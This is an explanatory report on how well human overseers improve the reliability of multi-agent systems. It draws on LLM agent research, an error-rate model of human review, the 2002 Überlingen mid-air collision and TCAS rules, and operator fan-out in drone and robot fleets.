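# Human-in-the-loop multi-agent systems where reliability and accountability matter: the evidence from ten cases

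## What these systems are and how to tell whether the human helps

In a human-in-the-loop multi-agent system, several automated agents do the work and at least one person has the authority to approve, correct or stop it. Air traffic control has worked roughly this way for decades, with a controller on the ground and automatic warning systems aboard the aircraft. Hospitals, robotaxi operators and software companies now run newer versions, many of which use large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. The person is there because errors in these fields are serious and someone must answer for them. However, a reviewer can make a result worse, and the only way to know whether the reviewer helped is to measure the effect.

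### Agents, orchestrator and overseer

An agent is a program or machine that observes, chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an LLM agent as a program that repeatedly plans a step, acts through its tools and observes the outcome. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents whose actions affect one another or a shared result. Two agents that edit the same file form a multi-agent system even if they never exchange messages.

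Consider a hypothetical insurer that receives 1,000 claims a day. One agent reads the customer's documents and extracts the date, the policy number and the sum. Another compares the claim with the policy, and a third looks for signs of fraud. An orchestrator, which is also an agent, divides the work among them and combines their findings into a proposed payment. The overseer is the claims officer, who has the authority to approve, correct or stop what the agents do. The orchestrator may reject another agent's output, but nobody can call it before a court or a regulator.

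### Where the person stands

People can give feedback before, during or after a task (Zou, Huang and colleagues, *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, 2025). Once the agents start work, the claims officer has four possible positions.

| Position | The officer's time per day | Errors the officer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving before action | 50 hours (1,000 claims at 3 minutes each) | Any error visible in the proposal, before money moves |
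| Watching and interrupting | Every hour the agents run, even if nothing goes wrong | Errors that unfold slowly enough to notice; steps already taken stand |
| Answering escalations | About 8 hours (50 claims at 10 minutes each) | Errors in the claims the agents hand over, and no others |
| Reviewing afterwards | 2.5 hours (a sample of 50 claims at 3 minutes each) | Repeats of the same error; the original only if the insurer can recover the money |

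Approval before action needs an approval gate, a point the system cannot pass until a person agrees. It offers the most protection but takes the most staff time, since 50 hours of review a day would occupy more than six full-time officers. An insurer with one officer could cut each review from three minutes to 30 seconds, but there is no reason to expect that officer to catch the same errors. The position of the gate matters too. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. An officer who approves the plan can therefore stop some errors with less work than one who sees only the finished output.

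Human monitoring works when events happen slowly enough for a person to react. Software agents often act too fast for that, and an error can pass through several of them before anyone intervenes. One person can also supervise only so many agents, a limit that researchers studying uncrewed vehicles have examined at length.

Escalation means that an agent hands a case or question to a person because it is uncertain or because a rule requires it. This saves most of the person's time, but the person sees only the errors in cases the agents escalate. LLMs frequently misstate their confidence, so a wrong claim that looks routine goes through without review. Fixed rules, such as "escalate everything above €10,000", do not depend on the agent's self-assessment, but they catch only what their author foresaw.

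Retrospective review, which means checking decisions after they take effect, suits payments better than surgery. It comes too late to protect the first patient or customer harmed by an error, but reviewing a random sample lets people estimate how often the agents are wrong, including in cases that no agent flagged. Many real systems use human review at more than one point, for example by requiring approval before large payments and checking a sample of small ones afterwards.

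### Why designers use several agents, and what goes wrong

Organisations end up with several agents partly because of how they are structured. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that business units automate their own work separately, and that the agents for hiring, computer access and payroll then have to deal with one another. Organisations also hope for better performance, since several agents can search in parallel, specialise, or check one another's output. But unlike a single agent, a team has to condense what each member has learned into messages, and loses details in the process.

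The Australian report of 2026 illustrates this with a travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with an empty "departure airport" field would have made the booking agent ask. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly states that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

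The best-known catalogue of such failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They collected 1,642 traces, meaning step-by-step records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups:

- System design issues made up 44.2% of failures. Examples are agents that disobey the task specification, repeat steps or lose the history of the conversation.
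- Misalignment between agents made up 32.3%, as when one agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification.
- Weak verification of the result made up the remaining 23.5%.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* bases its categories on a close analysis of 150 traces, with strong agreement between the human annotators (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect). An LLM labelled the full set, so the percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, but they used models that are now old, so these are not current failure rates.

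MAST's failure categories have aged better. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches them to three places for a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for calling the job finished. A claims officer who sees only the proposed payment is checking at the last of these places, but most of the failures in MAST began earlier. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the categories to agents that work for different parties and keep private information. Some MAST failures, such as losing a shared conversation, do not arise in that setting, but new ones do, such as one agent having a capability that the others never discover.

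MAST counts how teams fail but does not show whether one agent would have done better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 260 combinations of model, task and design across six benchmarks. Every design had the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. One design was a single agent. The four team designs were independent agents whose outputs a program simply joined together, a centralised team under an orchestrator, a decentralised team in which all agents exchanged messages, and a hybrid of the last two.

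On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the independent team lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70%. Overall, the average change was −0.3%. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could already solve about 45% of the tasks. The models date from 2025 and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide at best. The finding that results depend on how well the task divides is more convincing, because the traces show the mechanism. In Minecraft, agents spent their budget looking up and reporting things they could all already see.

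Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a central check. These figures are estimates, from the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification for independent teams was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. They succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so they failed 1.18 times as often (63.0% against 53.4%). A central check probably does limit errors, but by much less than a comparison of 17.2 with 4.4 would suggest.

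In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (November 2026) audited nine published studies and found that many compare a whole team with one quick attempt by one agent. When the single agent could also make several attempts, or had a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. In one of the audited studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 74.7% for a plain vote among five separate answers. The paper also proves that conversation between agents cannot add information when they all hold the same evidence. Conversation can still help by making the agents compute for longer, but running one agent for longer can also help.

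Teams of agents do better on tasks where a machine can score every attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the best result from ten teams of ten agents with the best from 100 agents working alone, using the same model on 12 long technical tasks. The teams won on 10 of the 12. On one task, writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. A single team of 100 did worse than the ten small teams on all four tasks where it was tested, and adding a manager to assign the work made the small teams do worse. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents reproducing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, another task where software can test each step.

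Insurance payments, diagnoses and legal opinions have no automatic scorer, so a person has to check them. None of these experiments measured the error rate of human checkers.

### Reliability, adaptability and accountability

All three words turn up in most brochures for these systems. They are useful only when they refer to something an outsider could observe.

Reliability here means the error rate over a stated set of cases and how consistently the system handles the same case when it comes up again. For the insurer, the error rate is the share of payments that turn out to be wrong on a careful second examination.

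Adaptability is how the system behaves in conditions its designers did not foresee. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) treats this as robustness and points to a rule from vehicle safety engineering: define the conditions a system is meant for, detect when it has left them, and fall back to something safe. Suppose a flood brings the insurer 10,000 claims in one day, with damage reports in a format the agents have never met. An observer can see whether the error rate climbs and whether the agents stop or keep guessing. The flood is also a common-cause event, meaning that it makes many agents fail or ask for help at the same time. If half the claims escalate and each takes ten minutes to review, the officer faces more than 800 hours of work by evening. The arrangement worked comfortably at 50 escalations a day, but it no longer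 provides oversight at this volume, even though every agent followed its rules.

Accountability exists when a named party can explain an outcome, correct it and answer for it. Zou and colleagues argue that a person in the loop makes this simpler, since the operator can often serve as the responsible party. Naming an operator establishes who answers for an outcome, but it does little to help that person explain it, which in a team of agents may require piecing together records from several of them. It also doesn't give the operator the time or authority to correct it. For example, an officer who clears 1,000 claims at 30 seconds each is named on every claim but could explain very few. Al-Refai and colleagues ask for logs that resist tampering, a route for human override and clear boundaries of responsibility.

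### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the insurer's agents are wrong in 5% of claims. The officer corrects 80% of those errors but introduces errors into 2% of the claims the agents got right, for example by misreading a policy clause and changing a proper payment. The errors the officer misses are 20% of 5%, or 1.0% of all claims. The errors the officer introduces are 2% of the other 95%, or 1.9%. The officer therefore reduces the error rate from 5% to 2.9%.

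If the agents improve until they err in only 1% of claims and the officer does not change, missed errors fall to 0.2%. Spoiled claims rise slightly, to 1.98%, because there are more correct claims to spoil. The final error rate is about 2.2%, more than double the agents' rate without the officer.

In general, if *e* is the agents' error rate, *c* the share of errors the overseer repairs and *s* the share of correct outputs the overseer spoils, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*. Review lowers the error rate only when *e* is greater than *s*/(*s* + *c*). For this officer, that threshold is 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the same threshold for agents that revise their answers after hearing from other agents. The formula applies to any reviewer, human or agent, so a reviewer who sometimes spoils correct outputs will raise the error rate once *e* falls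 below the threshold.

This treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. At the 1% rate, the officer corrects 8 claims in every 1,000 and introduces errors into about 20. Review is still worthwhile if the average agent error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as the average error the officer introduces. A missed fraud may well be that much worse than a payment that arrives a week late.

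It also treats *c* as fixed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, lowers *c*. If the officer comes to trust the agents and catches 40% of their errors instead of 80%, the original 5% error rate becomes 4.9% (3.0% missed plus 1.9% spoiled). The insurer is then paying for 50 hours of review a day to reduce errors by 0.1 percentage points, while its records show a human approval on every claim. Better agents make fewer errors, but they may also make the officer less likely to catch those that remain, since someone who has seen 99 good claims in a row has less reason to look hard at the next.

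The most important measure is joint performance, the quality of the final result after both agents and overseer have acted. It needs to be compared with the agents alone, to see whether review adds anything, and with the person alone, to see whether the agents do. In Google's g-AMIE, where AI agents interview the patient and a doctor signs off, the doctors' edits sometimes made diagnoses worse. If the claims officer, working from the documents without agents, would be wrong in only 2% of claims, then the joint error rate of 2.9% is better than the agents' 5% but worse for customers than the officer working alone. The insurer might accept the extra errors for the sake of speed, but it should know that it is doing so. Zou and colleagues complain that evaluations of people working with agents usually ignore the time and effort the people put in, so they don't show how much time or effort the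 agents save.

The operator has to keep the agents' output as it stood before review to tell which of the overseer's changes fixed errors and which introduced them. To estimate *c*, the operator can put known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue and measure how often overseers catch them. To estimate *s*, the operator needs someone independent to judge the cases the overseer changed. A study that reports only the final error rate, or only how often people agreed with the machine, leaves the overseer's contribution unknown.

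### The ten cases

The cases come from aviation, uncrewed vehicles, robotaxis, medicine, software and law. The selection favours fields where mistakes have serious consequences, a person has authority over automated agents, and a public record shows what that person did or had a duty to do. Cases with only one agent are included for their evidence about human review.

Much of this report covers older automation because teams of LLM agents have only recently been used outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in 2026 and found many organisations with several agents, but few that had deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding tools, which already hand sub-tasks to worker agents.

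Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. An accident investigation can reconstruct one chain of events almost minute by minute, but it can't provide an error rate. Simulations and trials can, but only under conditions the researchers chose. Data from routine operation would be best for most purposes, but the operator usually holds it and has little reason to publish how often its reviewers miss problems.

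Public evidence is scarcest in insurance and finance, where firms are deploying agents but publish little about how well their reviewers perform. There is not much more evidence on power grids, large computing centres and communication networks. The survey by Al-Refai and colleagues covers these three fields, along with autonomous vehicles and robots. In every field, it found inadequate human oversight of agents and no standard way to evaluate whether the agents deserve trust.

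## The Überlingen collision of 2002: a controller and the aircraft's warning systems gave opposite orders

Air traffic controllers use radar and radio to keep aircraft apart, and if that fails, a computer in each cockpit tells the pilots whether to climb or descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, the controller and the computer gave a Russian passenger jet opposite orders near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The controller told the crew to descend, and seven seconds later the computer told them to climb. They descended and hit a cargo jet whose computer had also told its crew to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

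The best evidence is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal air accident investigation agency. The investigators had the flight recorders of both aircraft, the radar data and the memory of the passenger jet's collision-avoidance computer, so they could time most events to the second.

### How two aircraft agree on an escape

The cockpit computer belongs to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), a booklet by the FAA, the United States aviation regulator, traces the idea to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Early designs failed partly because two aircraft in danger must not choose the same escape, and that takes a reliable link between them. TCAS has such a link, and works like this:

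1. The computer sends out a radio query. Every nearby aircraft with a working transponder (an automatic radio beacon) replies, usually with its altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing.
2. Successive replies show how fast the gap is closing. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time left until the closest approach. The two aircraft at Überlingen were closing at about 710 knots, so when they were 7.11 nautical miles apart they had 36 seconds.
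3. If they are going to pass too close, the computer calls out "traffic, traffic". At high altitude this comes about 48 seconds ahead. The crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but not manoeuvre yet.
4. At about 35 seconds the computer issues a resolution advisory (RA), which is an order to climb or descend. The two computers coordinate over a data link, so that if one chooses "climb" the other chooses "descend".
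5. The pilot switches off the autopilot and has five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. The computer recalculates every second, and can call for a steeper climb or descent or, under some conditions, reverse the order.

No controller takes part in this. The two computers form a small multi-agent system, although neither is a complete agent, because a pilot has to fly the manoeuvre it selects.

### The night shift in Zurich

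The collision happened over Germany, but a Swiss company, Skyguide, controlled that airspace from Zurich. Two controllers were on duty that night. At about 21:15 (times here are UTC, two hours behind local time), one of them went to rest in a lounge beyond calling distance. Skyguide's managers had known about this unofficial arrangement for years and tolerated it.

The controller who stayed was responsible for all of Zurich's airspace and part of the supervisor's job. Neither man had known that a delayed Airbus would soon need guidance into Friedrichshafen airport. The Airbus was on a different radio frequency at the next workstation, so the controller had to roll his chair between the two desks to talk to all the pilots.

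Technicians were also changing the way Zurich divided its upper airspace that night, and the controller lost several safeguards:

- The radar was in a fallback mode without its visual conflict alert, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not realise that the alert was off, and nothing on the screen showed it. A separate audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room noticed it.
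- The technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to phone Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. Meanwhile a conflict alert went off in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring control centre, at 21:33:24. Controllers there tried eleven times to phone Zurich and could not get through.
- In May 2001, aircraft had come too close together while the same controller was working alone. Skyguide responded by adding a scale bar to its radar screens, to help controllers judge distances. On the night of the collision he was working without that too.

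Skyguide had put extra staff in the control room because of the work, including a manager and a technical system manager. Nobody had explained their role to the controller, so he did not ask them for help.

The cargo jet, a Boeing 757, reached 36,000 feet at 21:29:50. The crew of the passenger jet, a Tupolev 154, called Zurich from the same height 21 seconds later, when the aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart. The controller did not notice the conflict. He had until 21:33:49 to order the Tupolev to descend and keep the aircraft properly separated, but he gave the order one minute later, at 21:34:49.

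The BFU still concluded that the fallback radar was good enough for safe operation, and that one controller could normally have handled three aircraft. It put more weight on the staffing, because nobody was at the second desk to notice what the first controller had missed.

### The last 50 seconds

| Time | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Has not yet acted on the conflict | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic"; the copilot has left his seat |
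| 21:34:49 | Begins an order to descend to 35,000 feet, quickly | The commanding pilot calls for a descent before the order ends | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the order | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the flying pilot is already pushing the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain obeys within about two seconds |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | The crew acknowledge and keep descending | Descending |
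| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "increase descent"; the captain obeys |
| 21:35:19 | Is dealing with the Airbus and misses the Boeing's call | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb"; the crew keep descending | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew had been following the Boeing on their TCAS display for a minute and a half when the controller called, so his order to descend fitted a danger they already expected. Only the copilot, who had no official role on that flight and was sitting behind the pilots, objected that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The commanding pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller's second order ended the discussion. The controller also told them the Boeing was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left, so the commanding pilot looked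 for it in the wrong part of the sky.

The controller could not see either RA. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent did not appear until 21:35:24. By then he had watched the Tupolev start down, decided he had solved the problem, and turned back to the Airbus. His only other source of information about the Boeing's RA was the crew's radio call, which came 23 seconds after it. The captain had been flying alone, and the frequency had been busy with the controller's orders to the Tupolev. When the call went out, both Boeing pilots began talking at once, and the Airbus was calling on the other frequency.

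### Either order would have worked alone

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. The Boeing had been cruising at about 36,000 feet, and the collision took place 1,100 feet lower. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS and the Tupolev had flown the same descent, it would have passed roughly 1,100 feet beneath the Boeing. According to simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS.

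This was a failure of design as well as of people. The controller and TCAS could give the same aircraft conflicting orders. TCAS does not take radio instructions into account, and the controller could learn of an RA only from a crew, who had to fly the manoeuvre before reporting it. Only the Tupolev's pilots knew that their orders conflicted, and they had seconds to decide which to follow. They also may not have known that the Boeing would be receiving the opposite RA to theirs, which is why disobeying an RA is so dangerous.

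The written rules gave the pilots little help in choosing between the two orders. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in a traffic conflict. ICAO warned against manoeuvring opposite to an RA, but in an annex of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller had priority. The Tupolev's manual described following the controller's instructions correctly as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision. A 1998 European leaflet told pilots to follow the RA if the controller gave a conflicting order at the same time, but it had no legal force for either aircraft.

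Ambiguity is only part of the explanation. The Tupolev's manual also explicitly prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an RA, and the crew made one. They had passed a course on TCAS, but none of them had practised with it in a simulator, and their airline knew of no earlier alert they had faced. A written rule is a weak defence against a controller's urgent order to do the opposite.

### The same conflict over Japan, 17 months earlier

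On 31 January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, almost collided near the city of Yaizu with 677 people aboard. A controller had told the wrong flight to descend. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller and kept descending, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The supervisor tried to intervene but called a flight number that was not in the area, as Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* recounts. The 747 dived at the last moment, and the aircraft missed each other by tens of metres vertically. A bulletin on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, attributes the escape to chance. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) reported that 88 passengers and 12 crew were injured.

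That article, published in June 2001, described how the pilot had obeyed the controller's instruction to descend after a TCAS order to climb, so the essential facts were public a year before Überlingen. According to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, the Japanese investigators later recommended that ICAO give TCAS orders priority over the controller's. But their investigation took a year and five months, and the final report came out on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

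### What changed

BFU made the same recommendation in October 2002, and ICAO changed its procedures the following year. Pilots must now follow an RA even if a controller orders something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The SKYbrary bulletin adds that they must follow it even if they think they can see the other aircraft. This is sensible, since a pilot can hardly judge another aircraft's height by eye at night and at high altitude. Having the Boeing in sight for most of the last minute did not help the Tupolev's crew avoid it.

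Both aircraft carried version 7 of the collision-avoidance software. If one crew went the wrong way, the software could reverse a resolution advisory (its order to climb or descend), but only once the aircraft that would now climb was more than 100 feet above the other. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending almost together, less than 100 feet apart in height, so neither computer reversed its order. Engineers had designed a better reversal rule before the accident. Eurocontrol found in a simulation that this rule would have produced a reversal in time to prevent the collision, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed it.

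Version 7.1 allows more reversals when two aircraft follow each other up or down. The FAA describes this change as a response to the Japanese and German cases. Some pilots had responded to the order "adjust vertical speed, adjust" by moving the wrong way, and the new version replaced it with "level off, level off". The standard was ready in June 2008. SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* lists the European regulation on collision avoidance that followed in December 2011. The regulation gave existing aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision, to change over.

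A third remedy is to send each RA automatically to the controller's screen. BFU recommended in 2004 that ICAO develop this, but each air traffic service still decides whether to use it. It would stop some controllers from unknowingly contradicting TCAS. At Überlingen the warning might have come too late, because the controller's first order ended just as the RAs began. His screen refreshed every 12 seconds, so the warning could have appeared anywhere from just before his second order to several seconds after it, and he would have had to be looking at the screen to see it.

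ACAS X, developed for the FAA, is the designated successor to TCAS. TCAS uses rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand. For ACAS X, engineers built a statistical model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, including pilots who respond late or not at all. A computer then worked out in advance which advisory gives the best expected balance between preventing collisions and avoiding needless alarms in each situation, and stored the results in a table for use in flight. The airliner version can coordinate with older TCAS units, and another version is for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS X selects advisories differently from TCAS, but airline pilots are still expected to obey them.

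### Do crews comply, and has it made flying safer?

The FAA's safety studies estimated from modelling that the number of near mid-air collisions with TCAS was less than 10% of the number without it. That figure includes some near collisions that TCAS itself causes, and it depends on pilots responding in the way the software was designed for.

Crews don't always follow a resolution advisory (RA) as intended. Before TCAS went into wide use, an analysis of radar data suggested that in 90% of cases an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet to resolve an RA. In service, crews often moved much further, which disrupted controllers' work and helped to prompt version 7. Experience in service also revealed that some crews responded to "adjust vertical speed" by moving in the wrong direction. A clear priority rule removes one reason for disobeying, but a startled pilot can still misread an order.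 Airbus has fitted some aircraft with an autopilot that flies the RA while the crew watch and can take over.

Two later collisions show the limits of TCAS. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner. The business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting, and TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that does not reply. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided a few hundred feet above the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67. TCAS does not issue RAs that close to the ground, so the jet's crew heard only "traffic, traffic". TCAS issued no RA in either case, so a rule about whom to obey made no difference.

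### Who answered for it

The BFU cannot legally assign blame. It found that the immediate causes were the controller's late order and the Tupolev crew's manoeuvre against the RA. The underlying causes were the contradictory rules on TCAS and Skyguide's tolerance of one-man night shifts. Skyguide was the most widely criticised party in the report and accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

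The controller never stood trial. In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and both children in the collision went to the controller's home and killed him. In September 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. The four convicted were responsible for the conditions the controller had worked in. Three received suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine.

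Civil liability was less clear. In 2006 a German court held that Germany was liable to the Russian airline because it had never lawfully transferred control of the airspace to Skyguide. Those involved had assumed for years that a letter of agreement between the two air traffic services determined who was in charge. The parties later settled.

Japan focused on the individuals. Its Supreme Court upheld the convictions of the controller and the supervisor in 2010, and both received suspended sentences. Punishing them may have satisfied a demand for accountability, but it did not clarify whether pilots should follow the controller or the warning system when the two conflict.

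### Why a fixed rule works here

The case for always following TCAS rests partly on how narrow its task is. It uses the distance, bearing and altitude of nearby aircraft to choose only whether the crew should climb or descend, and how fast. Engineers could therefore test it in millions of simulated encounters before relying on it. By the time TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA), the controller has usually already failed to keep the aircraft safely apart, so a rule that put the controller first would have the crew disregard their last defence just when they needed it.

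The BFU argues that a crew facing an RA has no better basis for a decision than TCAS does. A pilot who second-guessed RAs would therefore correct almost none of the computer's errors and would override some of its correct orders, making the result worse on average. The problem is more serious because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft's maneuvers. If each crew followed RAs 90% of the time, independently of the other, both would comply in only 81% of encounters. A crew that stays level at least leaves the other some room, but one that maneuvers opposite to its RA can cancel out the other's escape.

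However, the rule applies "unless it would endanger the aircraft", and that exception could cover the Japanese case, where the 747's captain chose not to climb because he feared the aircraft would stall. This is why BFU asked for a second, stricter rule that pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an RA. Under that rule, a captain who believes he cannot climb may level off, but he may not continue down. Warnings about the ground also take priority over TCAS, so pilots have a short ranking of which instructions to follow.

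The rule depends on three conditions. Every crew must know it and have practised it, or the coordination between the computers is useless. The system must also withhold orders where they would be unreliable, as TCAS does near the ground. Finally, an outsider must be able to say what a correct order would have been, which is fairly easy when the aim is to keep two aircraft apart. Software agents that receive conflicting instructions rarely have so few possible actions, so a rule that simply put the machine first would be much harder to defend for them.

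## One operator supervising many uncrewed vehicles

On the night of the Überlingen collision, the Zurich controller was guiding one aircraft at one desk while two others converged on the screen at the next. People who supervise drones and ground robots also have to divide their attention, but among more vehicles. Researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of vehicles one person can supervise without performance falling. A short formula estimates it, but the estimate is far too high if the formula leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting for the person.

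### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* starts from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work after the operator turns away before its performance drops below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore that performance, including working out what is wrong and deciding what to do.

Each robot alternates between neglect and interaction, so it takes up this share of the operator's time:

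interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

The fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The extra 1 is the robot the operator is helping while the others run by themselves. If a drone can fly alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is 300/30 + 1 = 11. The operator helps each drone in turn and gets back to the first after 330 seconds, just as it needs help again. In this schedule, the operator never rests and no two drones need help at the same time.

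Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction time and neglect time are not fixed. An operator with more robots has more to remember, so each interaction takes longer. An operator who distrusts a robot steps in early, which shortens its neglect time. Designers can also raise neglect time by making a robot slower, which improves the fan-out but may reduce the amount of work done.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They add both delays to the interaction time:

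fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 30 seconds before its 30 seconds of help, the fan-out falls from 11 to 300/60 + 1 = 6. With six drones, the operator is busy for 180 seconds of each 360-second cycle. Without that spare time, the drones would wait longer, and a waiting drone is already performing below the acceptable level. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit rather than a prediction. They cite earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

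Designers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, used it to choose fleet sizes for an experiment. In pilot studies, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds, taking manual control about 38, and relaunching a charged drone about 5. Since relaunches made up half the interactions, these figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12.

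### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 100 delivery robots, each of which asks for help every 50 minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering all 100 takes 50 minutes, so one operator would be busy the whole time. Keeping each operator busy less than 70% of the time takes two people on duty. Covering two posts around the clock takes at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays and sickness.

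The operator needs spare time because requests arrive unevenly. In a standard single-queue model, with random arrivals and answers of varying length, robots wait an average of 30 seconds if the operator is busy half the time. The average wait rises to 70 seconds if the operator is busy 70% of the time, and to four and a half minutes at 90%. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects would occupy a shared operator for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It bases this estimate on measurements of one robot, and warns that such averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait.

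If the robots fail independently, a large fleet is fairly predictable. The 100 robots make about 20 requests in ten minutes, and rarely more than 30. A common-cause event, like the flood in the insurance example, removes this predictability. For robots it might be a network failure, a storm, a faulty software update or a power cut like the one that stranded robotaxis in San Francisco. If it multiplies requests by ten, the staffing changes as follows:

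| | Ordinary conditions | Ten times as many requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the whole fleet | One every 30 seconds | One every 3 seconds |
| Operators needed if they never pause | 1 | 10 |
| Operators needed at no more than 70% busy | 2 | 15 |

With only the usual two operators on duty, about 20 robots would be running at any time, two would be getting help, and the other 78 would be waiting for around 20 minutes each. The company could pay 13 extra people to sit idle on most days, train other staff to step in, or build robots that can wait safely. A delivery robot can park on the pavement, but a small drone may have only 10 to 20 minutes of battery. If all the robots have the same problem, one command to the whole group may also solve it, as long as the interface allows group commands and the network can still deliver them.

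### What happened in the laboratory

Cummings and Mitchell tested their extended formula on 12 people, nine of them officer trainees or serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on missions against enemy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. One session had 7 events that required a change of plan, and the other had 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

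- The first showed the schedule as a table.
- The second showed it as a graphical timeline.
- The third also highlighted busy periods and suggested how to relieve them.
- The fourth used the timeline and armed and fired weapons by itself, unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Operators' failure to notice problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, and the drop was 36% even with the most automated version. The version with suggestions did worst in the harder session. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of their four aircraft and could not control them effectively. Three people per version is too few to rank the designs, but the experiment shows how software meant to reduce workload can draw attention away from the vehicles.

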